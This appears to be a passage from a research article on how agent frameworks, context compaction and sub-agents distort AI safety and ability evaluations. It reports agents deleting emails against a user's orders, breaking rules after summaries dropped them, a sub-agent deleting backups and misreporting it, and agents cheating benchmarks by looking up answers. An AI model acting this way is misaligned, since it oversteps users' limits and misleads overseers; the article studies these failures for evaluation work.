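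Other text enters the context from outside the conversation. Agents can save notes in memory files and read them in later sessions. GraphScope's *Dissecting Claude Code* (2026), an outside analysis of the program's code, describes a background process that reworks these notes after at least 24 hours and five new sessions. A model may therefore read notes that differ from anything written in an earlier session. Copying the memory files before and after each run would preserve a record of the notes.

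Frameworks also add their own instructions. In *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, Sung captured the requests that Claude Code sends to the model. They included system text that the user had not typed and a side request for a summary of the conversation in under 50 characters. Even captured traffic can be incomplete. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes a gateway, a program that relays requests to various providers. The gateway can have another model summarise the history and then insert the summary as system text. A recording made before the gateway would contain the original history instead of the summary.

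With OpenAI's interface, a customer can leave the conversation on OpenAI's servers and send only the newest message with the ID of the previous response. The log of that request contains one message out of perhaps hundreds, so the evaluator has to save every turn as it happens. When a customer triggers compaction by hand, the compacted item omits tools that the developer added during the conversation, so a model that stops using a delete tool may no longer have it.

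Tools that run on the provider's servers hide intermediate work. In Anthropic's example of a web search, the response reports 63,000 input tokens and a further 270,000 read from a cache over several internal calls. These totals show that more than one call took place, but not what each call contained. Anthropic's SDK can also treat the total as the length of the conversation and compact the conversation far too early.

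### What summaries drop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, asked an agent running on the open-source assistant OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to take no action until she told it to. It tried to delete emails anyway and continued after she ordered it to stop. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue wrote that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to Yue.

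In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar case 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when it received a scripted message to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so losing the instruction was not the only problem. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

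A long conversation might weaken a rule even without compaction. Chen (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Governance Decay*. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models took the forbidden action in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. One model, GLM-5.1, obeyed the rule throughout a longer, uncompacted conversation. It broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The longer conversation had only 5,900 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about much longer ones.

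The model that wrote the summary affected how often the rule was broken more than the model that acted on it. GLM broke the rule in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke it in 93% of sessions with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 sessions, but the differences are large. If an evaluator has a cheaper model write the summaries, as Inspect allows, the results partly depend on that model.

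Compaction did not increase violations of rules in the system message, which the software preserved, but it raised violations of standing user instructions by 50 percentage points. Compaction affected company-specific rules most, because models tend to refuse things like leaking personal data even when no rule forbids it. When Chen limited the length of summaries, the violation rate was 28% with a limit of 15 words and 7% with a limit of 300.

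Estimates of how many instructions survive compaction differ widely. The methods tested by Wang and colleagues kept 17% on average, while *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% survived in 44 real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues inserted single instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, many stitched together from separate ones, and relied mainly on open models. In the real sessions, more than a third of the instructions described features of the software the agent was building, and summaries lost only 6.2% of these. The summaries lost 36.8% of the instructions about what the agent should leave alone, which are closer to the rules in a safety test.

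Benchmark scores may barely change when an agent's rules are lost from its context. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program without copying it, wrapping it or going online. On average, the first summary of the context omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers had the context summarised more often. The agents could recover their progress from files on disk, but the rules existed only in the context. Cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the loss of the rules can't explain why it started.

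Summaries can also contain permissions or restrictions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked the summaries of two open-weight models against a list of what each task allowed. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and false approvals in 0.1% and 1.3%. In one case, a man had approved a change and then withdrawn his approval, but the summary presented the approval as still valid.

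To measure the effect, Chu restored the environment to the moment of compaction and reran the agent with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu pooled the larger group after seeing the results, so this evidence is only suggestive. The planned test of invented restrictions found no significant effect. An invented restriction could still mislead an evaluator, who might credit the model with caution when it was following a rule from its own faulty notes.

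### Anthropic's postmortem of Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could raise the setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it the wrong tradeoff.

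Anthropic introduced the caching bug on 26 March. A provider can process a prompt with less computation when the beginning of it is still in a cache, but the cached copy is gone after an hour of inactivity. Anthropic therefore decided to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. Instead, Claude Code had the server clear it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept only its most recent block of reasoning, and if the user sent a message while it was using a tool, it lost the reasoning from the current job too. As it continued working, it had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

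On 16 April, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. The limit capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

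The caching bug was the hardest to find. It passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce. One was an experiment with message queues on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the version customers used. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

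Idle sessions were a corner case in Anthropic's tests, but some customers used them regularly. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 open and estimates that he did more of his prompting in such sessions than in new ones. The three changes also reached different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback.

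The three faults did not affect the plain API because they were all in what Claude Code sent to it: an effort setting, an instruction to clear reasoning, and a system prompt. Developers who called the same models directly chose these themselves. The changes did reach the Claude Agent SDK, so an evaluator who ran tests through the SDK in those weeks could have measured a weaker agent than an evaluator who used the API.

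The stored conversation might not have helped expose the caching bug, because this kind of clearing happens on the server and leaves the customer's copy of the history intact. The field that counts cleared turns should have shown the bug, if anyone had logged that field and noticed the clearing repeat on every request.

### A user's audit

Before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, published an audit of her own sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the audit covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and notes that the postmortem does not verify all of the audit's claims. The figures below for code reads and warnings come from Claw Times, which took them from The Register. The February date comes from PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

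| Claim in the audit | Anthropic's postmortem |
|---|---|
| Claude Code became worse at complex engineering | Confirms a real decline, with three causes |
| The decline began in February | Does not confirm; its earliest cause dates from 4 March |
| Depth of thinking had fallen about 67% by late February | Does not address |
| Claude read code 2 times before an edit on average, down from 6.6 | Does not confirm the figures, but describes odd tool choices |
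| Automatic warnings about stopping early, dodging responsibility or seeking permission rose from none before 8 March to about 10 a day | Does not address; the timing fits the lower effort setting |

The warnings cover the period to the end of March, so the length limit cannot have caused any of them, and the caching bug could have contributed only in the last six days.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) disputed the measurement of thinking. He wrote that a new setting hid the reasoning from the display and from transcripts stored on users' machines, but did not reduce it. He also said that Opus 4.6 had been adjusting the length of its own thinking since 9 February, a change the postmortem doesn't mention.

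That change may have done some harm. In a later post, bcherny described five transcripts from a user whose requests all used high effort. The turns in which Claude invented details contained no reasoning, while those with deep reasoning were correct. Anthropic was still investigating.

An empty reasoning field in a stored session can therefore mean either that the model did not reason or that the framework did not save its reasoning. Even when the field is full, the model may not have had that reasoning on the next turn, because the caching bug could remove it.

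### Sub-agents and scripts

A main agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with its own context. The main agent writes a description of the subtask, and the sub-agent works through its own loop of tool calls. Only the sub-agent's final report returns to the main agent, much like the result of a tool. The main transcript may therefore contain only the request and a one-paragraph report, even if the sub-agent took a hundred steps.

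Steps missing from the transcript may be recorded elsewhere. Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* examines a session in which Claude Code stored the work of more than 15 sub-agents in separate files. An evaluator who collects only the main file would miss that work. Sub-agents may also run on a different model. InfoQ reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that only the detailed logs showed this.

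Some agent frameworks let the model write a program that calls tools, and they record the whole program as one step. Suppose the program checks 300 files, deletes those more than 30 days old and prints "Removed 212 files". The trace contains the code and that message. The code shows how the model meant to choose the files, but not which ones the program deleted. If the program also tried to delete a protected file, was refused and continued, the trace might omit the refusal. The evaluator would need a record from the delete tool with one entry for each call.

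### A prohibition lost on the way

Summaries and delegation can together make an obedient model look disobedient. Suppose the user whose server has a full disk asks an agent to free 40 GB under `/srv` and forbids it to touch `/srv/backups`. The agent clears 12 GB of cached files and reads so many folder listings that the framework replaces the history with a summary. The summary includes the goal, the 12 GB already cleared and the largest remaining folders (backups at 85 GB and logs at 9 GB), but omits the instruction not to touch the backups.

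The main agent then gives a sub-agent the subtask "Free at least 28 GB under /srv, largest folders first". The sub-agent deletes Monday's backup and reports that it "recovered 30 GB by removing old archives".

| Text | Contains the prohibition? |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes |
| The main agent's context before compaction | Yes |
| The summary and the main agent's context afterwards | No |
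| The subtask and the sub-agent's context | No |
| The full history in the evaluation software | Yes |

A reviewer who reads the full history will see the prohibition at the top and a missing backup at the end. The main agent no longer had the prohibition when it wrote the subtask, so the sub-agent never received it. As with any rule lost in a summary, the deletion is a failure of the agent but does not show that the model ignores rules.

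If the model under test wrote the summary, the omission is that model's fault, though it is closer to carelessness than to disobedience. If the framework used a cheaper model for summaries, the fault may lie with a model that the evaluator never meant to test. Putting the prohibition in the main agent's system message would probably have preserved it through compaction, but the sub-agent would have received it only if the framework or the main agent passed it on.

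### The case for a shorter context

Without trimming or summaries, a long run ends when the context is full, and the evaluator gets no result. Cost also grows quickly, because each call resends the accumulated history. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each of 200 steps sends about 40 million tokens in total. If the framework replaces the history with a 3,000-token summary after every 50 steps, the total falls to about 11 million. The saving in money is smaller because caching reduces the price of repeated text.

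A shorter context can also improve the model's responses. Anthropic warns that response quality falls as a conversation grows, and Salle and colleagues cite its report that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 29%. If a product compacts its history in normal use, it should also do so when tested.

None of these reasons requires the evaluator to discard the original text. To judge the model's conduct, the evaluator needs the context the model received at each decision, including any system text, memory and summaries. The record must also include the model's reply and settings such as reasoning effort. For delegated work, it must include the subtask, the sub-agent's contexts and tool calls, and the name of its model. If a provider encrypts the summary, even a complete log of the conversation won't show what the summary kept. A test that depends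 on a rule given early in the conversation should therefore use a summariser whose output people can read.

Developers can also keep the rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy users' constraints into a separate list, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen reinserted the rule after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. Like SilentGuard, both methods change the agent under test.

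Chu's method of rerunning the agent can help settle a disputed case if the evaluator has saved the state of the environment at the moment of compaction. In the backup example, the evaluator would put the prohibition back into both the summary and the subtask and repeat the run several times. If the sub-agent still deletes backups about as often, the missing rule was probably not the reason for the original deletion. If it stops, the original deletion most likely happened because the rule was not passed on.

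## How much the framework changes a score

Retries, silent errors and lost context can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. Researchers can measure the combined effect by running the same models on the same tasks with different frameworks. Most such comparisons measure ability, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measures safety.

### Safety scores with and without a framework

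Developers commonly test a model's safety by sending it questions directly and scoring the answers. Gringras asked whether the results still hold when the model works inside a framework. The study used six models as they stood in February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered up to 2,617 questions, once by a direct call and once through each of three simple frameworks. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

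In the ReAct framework, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent framework, a second call to the same model criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise once. In the map-reduce framework, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls, known as workers, answer them, and a final call combines their answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks, the first three of which are multiple choice. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about the people in a short passage. TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A set of sycophancy questions tests whether it agrees with a user who has expressed strong opinions. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and contains 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse.

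| Benchmark | Safe answers, direct call | Change with ReAct | Change with multi-agent | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four pooled | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The changes are in percentage points. Those for single benchmarks cover only questions that a model answered both with and without the framework. Before collecting the data, Gringras decided that a difference of less than 2 points was too small to matter. By that rule, ReAct and the multi-agent framework made no practical difference to the pooled score, while map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

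The pooled figure for the multi-agent framework is small partly because a loss on BBQ offsets a gain on TruthfulQA. The framework's critic had instructions to look for bias, and accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The wording of the instructions lowered accuracy more than the extra calls did. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only how forcefully the instructions asked for a bias check. With the mildest instructions, every model's accuracy stayed within 4 points of its direct-call level. With the strongest, models answered "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions whose passage gave the answer, compared with 9.4% in direct calls.

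The gain on XSTest and OR-Bench also needs careful interpretation, because three-quarters of the requests are harmless and a framework that makes a model refuse less of everything will usually raise its score. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 improved by refusing 37.1% of harmless requests instead of 57.1%, but Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

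Suppose a question describes two people, Robert and Margaret, and asks which is bad with computers. The passage doesn't say, and one of the options is "Not answerable". Map-reduce might split this into two sub-questions, one about what the passage reveals and one about who is more likely to struggle. The worker that receives the second sub-question isn't given the options, so nothing indicates that it can decline to choose, and it may name someone. The final call includes the original question and options, but also the worker's confident answer.

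To check whether this was happening, Gringras recorded the prompts for 150 questions, 75 of which came with answer options. Only 8 of the 423 prompts the workers received contained anything that looked like an option. Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and had five models answer 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
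|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably explain most of the loss for three of the models, but not for GPT-5.2 or Llama 4. The note may also have helped, so the recovered share doesn't isolate the effect of the options. A smaller comparison also suggests that the missing options matter. LangChain's version of map-reduce, which shows every worker the original question, lowered DeepSeek's score by 4 points on 50 BBQ questions. Gringras's version lowered it by 28 points on the same questions. Two frameworks with the same name and general design can therefore give very different safety scores.

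The answer options were in the original question but missing from the step where the work was done, just as the prohibition on touching backups never reached the sub-agent. To an evaluator who read only the original question and the final answer, the model would have appeared to choose a stereotype over "Not answerable".

### Opposite effects on two models

Map-reduce barely changed the pooled sycophancy score, but it had large effects on two of the models.

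| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | With map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Average of the two | 30.0% | 31.0% | +1.0 |

Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor (the framework) depends on another (the model). Without an interaction, map-reduce would change both models' scores by about the same amount, and the average change would describe both. Here the changes differ by 35.6 points. An evaluator who saw only the average would conclude that map-reduce is harmless, although it made Opus 4.6 considerably more sycophantic.

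The framework also nearly erased the difference between the models. In direct calls, Opus 4.6 gave a non-sycophantic answer over four times as often as Llama 4, a gap of 38 points. With map-reduce, the gap was only 2.4 points, so an evaluator who tested only the map-reduce version would think the models were about equally sycophantic.

It is unclear why they moved in opposite directions. Gringras found that some sub-questions carried over the user's politics, values or opinions, and that sycophantic answers were more common when they did (74.6% against 60.3%). This happened in about half of Opus 4.6's questions and a quarter of Llama 4's. But DeepSeek carried over such details most often and lost only 4.2 points, and Gringras had not planned this analysis in advance. Part of Llama 4's gain may reflect its very low starting score. It nearly always agreed with the user, so anything that scrambled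 its answers would tend to raise its score.

Across all four benchmarks, the effect of map-reduce ranged from −15.5 points for Opus 4.6 to +0.9 for Llama 4.

### Question format and scoring

Gringras concluded that how a question is asked and scored matters more than the framework. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. In open-ended form, the share of safe answers was higher by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, open-ended scores were 9.2 points lower. The format also changed how the models ranked on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple choice, with 57.1% safe answers against 42.1% for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 led in open-ended form, with 75.0% against 60.0%.

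These gaps reflect changes in both the answer format and the scoring method. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by reading the letter the model chose, while another model judged the open-ended answers, so some of the difference may come from the judge.

The conclusion holds for the average framework but not for every one. In the main study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of framework only 0.5%. The 0.5% is an average over models and benchmarks, so opposite effects cancel. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst of the four set-ups were 47.5 points apart. Map-reduce also lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19 points. The format gap there was much smaller and in the opposite direction, since models did better when they answered without options. Losing the options halfway through and then having to pick one evidently affects models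 differently from answering an open question.

Faults in the evaluation software could change scores more than either effect. In a side test of commercial frameworks, two appeared to differ by 48 points on factual questions. The scoring program searched for a single capital letter, so it counted the "I" in answers such as "I can determine that..." as a choice of option I. Fixing this cut the gap to 15 points. In the same test, the software left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model ever chose "unknown", which looked like severe bias until Gringras noticed the omission. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by keyword, which would have created, reversed or overstated four of its five exploratory findings.

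Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 14.7 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and by 10.7 points when Gringras excluded them. Gringras also discarded 2,000 sycophancy answers that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Proxies and a possible conflict

The study measures bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, which are stand-ins for the dangers that worry safety evaluators most. It does not test deception, cyberattacks or help with weapons. Its models also had no chance to do damage, because their only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text. They used these tools in about a quarter of the ReAct runs. The small effect of ReAct is therefore weak evidence about agents that can run commands or send email.

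Gringras built the software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Small choices about prompts or how answers were read may have favoured that model, and an earlier Claude model had written the sycophancy questions. Simple favouritism is unlikely, though, because all six models ran through the same code and Opus 4.6 lost the most under map-reduce. Without Opus 4.6, the pooled loss from map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the effects of the other two frameworks are no longer statistically significant. Gringras calls for an independent replication with software built by a different model.

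### Gaps in ability scores

Frameworks can move ability scores further. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected examples in which the framework changed but the model stayed the same. Most come from SWE-bench, whose tasks are real bugs and feature requests from software projects, or from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line.

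| Benchmark | Model | Change of framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | SEAL, a standard framework, to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent to the framework of xAI, its developer | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | Before and after automatic tuning | 69.7% to 77.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent to a general-purpose framework | 68% to 34% |

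For comparison, the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro scored within 4.9 points of each other when they all used SEAL. The last row comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where one model's scores differed by almost 48 points between frameworks.

These examples show that large gaps occur, but not how common they are. Different teams built the frameworks with different budgets, and some teams had tuned theirs for the benchmark. People are also more likely to publish a gap of 15 points than a gap of one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test of three models with three frameworks on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The minimal framework had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the context, simplified the tools and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

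| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the framework moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one framework moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance between frameworks was 7.8 times the variance between models. The framework accounts for about 88% of the variance among the nine averages, the model for 3%, and the interaction between the two, together with chance, for 9%.

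That ratio depends a lot on the study's design. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and three frameworks that ranged from bare to elaborate. Gringras used models of very different quality and found the opposite order, with the model explaining 1.5% of the variation and the framework 0.5%. Neither result establishes which matters more in general.

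Each of the three models came first with one of the frameworks. The paper counts six rank reversals in nine comparisons as evidence that models and frameworks interact, but random rankings would produce 4.5 on average. With the improved framework, Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by one task in 200 attempts. The paper shows convincingly that the framework has a large effect on scores, but the reversals are weak evidence of an interaction.

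### A small test and an extreme case

τ-bench simulates customer service, with one model as the agent and another as the customer. It ships with four frameworks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models with all four. Switching frameworks changed a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one framework and came last in another.

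Each combination was tested on only 15 tasks, once each, so the largest shift amounts to four tasks. The researchers estimate that a rerun could change scores about as much as changing the framework did, and none of their significance tests found a reliable difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the agents and also played the simulated customer. The comparison is a reason to run a larger test, but it can't establish that frameworks change the ranking on τ-bench.

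The same researchers found a much clearer effect in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent must download trade records from an unreliable service and clean them up. On its public leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The framework handled the difficult work, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. In a test on one task, seven models submitted identical files.

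When the researchers gave these jobs to the models and compared the submissions with the correct records, the seven scores ranged from 0 to 1. Some of that range has little to do with judgement. Llama 3.3 could fetch most of the records when a framework handled the rest, but it submitted an empty result when it had to write them all out itself. The original grader also wrongly gave invented records the same 0.987 as correct ones. Correcting the grader alone would not have helped, because the framework would still have produced the same file for every model.

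In a safety test, a framework that blocked every deletion would likewise give a careful model and a reckless one the same score.

### Agreement between frameworks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far two frameworks agree about which models are better. In October 2026 they published an analysis of existing results from 22 benchmarks, with the main estimates based on nine. Their measure of agreement for a benchmark with *n* tasks is

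ρ = (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/*n*) / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/*n* + σ²ₘ𝒻 + σ²ₑ/*n*).

Here σ²ₘ is the variance from lasting differences between models, and σ²ₘₜ is the variance from some models being better at some tasks. The term σ²ₘ𝒻 is the variance from some models working better with some frameworks, and σ²ₑ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means that the frameworks rank the models identically, and 0 means that knowing one framework's ranking doesn't help predict the other's.

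The estimates ranged from 0.151 (plausible range 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, which tests work on live websites, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. The ranges are wide because most benchmarks had results from only two or three frameworks. The estimates also depend on which models were tested. If the models are all about equally good, σ²ₘ is small and agreement will be low however well the benchmark works.

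The formula shows why adding tasks may not help. As *n* grows, the terms divided by *n* vanish, but σ²ₘ𝒻 stays. If an evaluator averages each model's results over *k* frameworks, the reliability of the model ranking can never exceed

σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘ𝒻/*k*).

When the two variances are equal, this ceiling is 0.67 with two frameworks and 0.91 with ten. Adding unlimited tasks to Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300, would raise the ranking's reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

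When Hardy and colleagues ranked agents, each a fixed pair of model and framework, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 when they ranked models alone. A leaderboard can therefore be a reliable guide to which agent did best on its tasks but provide little evidence about which model is best.

In their pooled analysis, frameworks and models were about equally likely to have the larger overall effect, which doesn't support the idea that frameworks generally matter more. However, they found an 84% probability that the choice of framework affects which tasks an agent solves more than the choice of model does. Two frameworks with the same total score may fail on different tasks, which matters in a safety test if some failures are much worse than others.

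### Testing the model or the product

Researchers disagree about how to handle these effects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues treat the framework as a confounder, a hidden factor that distorts comparisons between models. They argue that nobody should compare models on long tasks unless they disclose the framework and either use the same one for every model or vary it on purpose.

The opposing view is that the model and framework form one product. Customers always use a model with some framework, so a score from a standard research framework may describe an agent that nobody will deploy. A good framework is also an achievement, and its contribution belongs in the score. Using one framework for every model isn't neutral, because any design suits some models better than others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues mention a framework from LangChain, tuned around one model, that scored lower with a different one.

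They accept this argument for deployment but not for ranking models. That seems right, and it removes much of the disagreement, since the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Hardy and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to decide what they want to rank before they measure anything.

Another reason not to rely on product tests alone is that once a company sells access to a model or publishes its weights, other people will put it into frameworks that the safety evaluator has never seen. Opus 4.6 did well on sycophancy in direct calls and much worse with map-reduce, so a good result in one product is weak evidence about the next. Tests of the model alone can also overstate a product's risk, as with the OpenAI models that compromised out-of-scope systems far less often when they ran with a production framework.

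| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One model in its production framework | How that product behaves | How the model behaves elsewhere |
| Each model in its developer's own framework | Which product does better | Whether the model or the framework made the difference |
| Several models in one shared framework | Which model does better in that framework | Whether the order holds in others |
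| One model in several frameworks | How sensitive that model is to the choice | Whether other models are equally sensitive |
| Several models, each in several frameworks | Average effects and interactions among those tested | Effects of very different frameworks |

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose that a benchmark can measure a model's ability only if the framework lets the model make every decision the benchmark is meant to test. Otherwise, the evaluator should either give those decisions back to the model or describe the score as a result for the whole system. The original version of ComtradeBench did not meet this condition for any model.

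Detecting an interaction takes at least two models and two frameworks. The nine combinations in the SWE-bench test cost only about $216 in model fees. But each combination needs enough tasks and repeated runs, because chance variation can look like an interaction in a small grid with single runs, such as the one on τ-bench.

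## What reading the traces finds and misses

Comparing frameworks can show that a score changed, but someone has to read the traces to find out why. Traces also contain differences that a score leaves out. UK AISI points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. One common pass rate, pass@k, counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. If the task is to free disk space, a model that deletes the backups on its first attempt and frees the space properly on its second would get full credit.

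### Looked-up answers and wrong credit cards

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced over 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or roughly 115,000 per run. That was too much for people to read, so the researchers used Docent, which analyses traces with language models, on the logs of four benchmarks. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, Docent can find broken tasks and framework faults as well as unexpected behaviour.

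| What the researchers found | How they found it | What it does to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents took shortcuts, such as looking up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets | Searching the logs | Raises it |
| Agents booked flights with the wrong credit card | Searching the logs | Often nothing, since few evaluations detect or penalise such acts |
| Test data had leaked to a τ-bench agent that received worked examples | Searching the logs | Makes it invalid |
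| An instruction not to guess led some models to withhold correct answers they had found | Searching the logs | Lowers it |
| Frameworks failed silently | Building the evaluation software | Lowers it |
| Providers changed the model behind a name without notice | Building the evaluation software | Could move it either way |

The researchers found the τ-bench leak only after paying for the runs and had to drop that agent from their results. Reading a few traces before the full test might have saved the money.

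A trace would probably not have exposed a changed model, because it would contain the model name the evaluator had requested and normal-looking replies. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, could also serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. Weave, the program that logged the model calls, had critical bugs too, which Kapoor and colleagues found and helped to fix.

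Government testers also use the same method. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using such tools to find and fix cases of cheating in the centre's own tests.

### Answers checked against the calls that ran

Docent relies on a language model's judgement, but a program can detect some faults by calculation. For *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) wrote such a program and ran it on 33,583 traces from 13 agents. The agents used simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Apart from the calendar, these tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so the program can calculate what a correct call would have returned. As a test, it replayed 10,396 successful calls from the logs and reproduced every result.

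The program accepts an answer only if it passes every check that applies:

- The required tools ran.
- They ran with the arguments that the task called for.
- If the task was to change something, such as booking an appointment, the right change took place.
- Every value in the answer is supported by a correct tool result, the request itself or a simple calculation from them.

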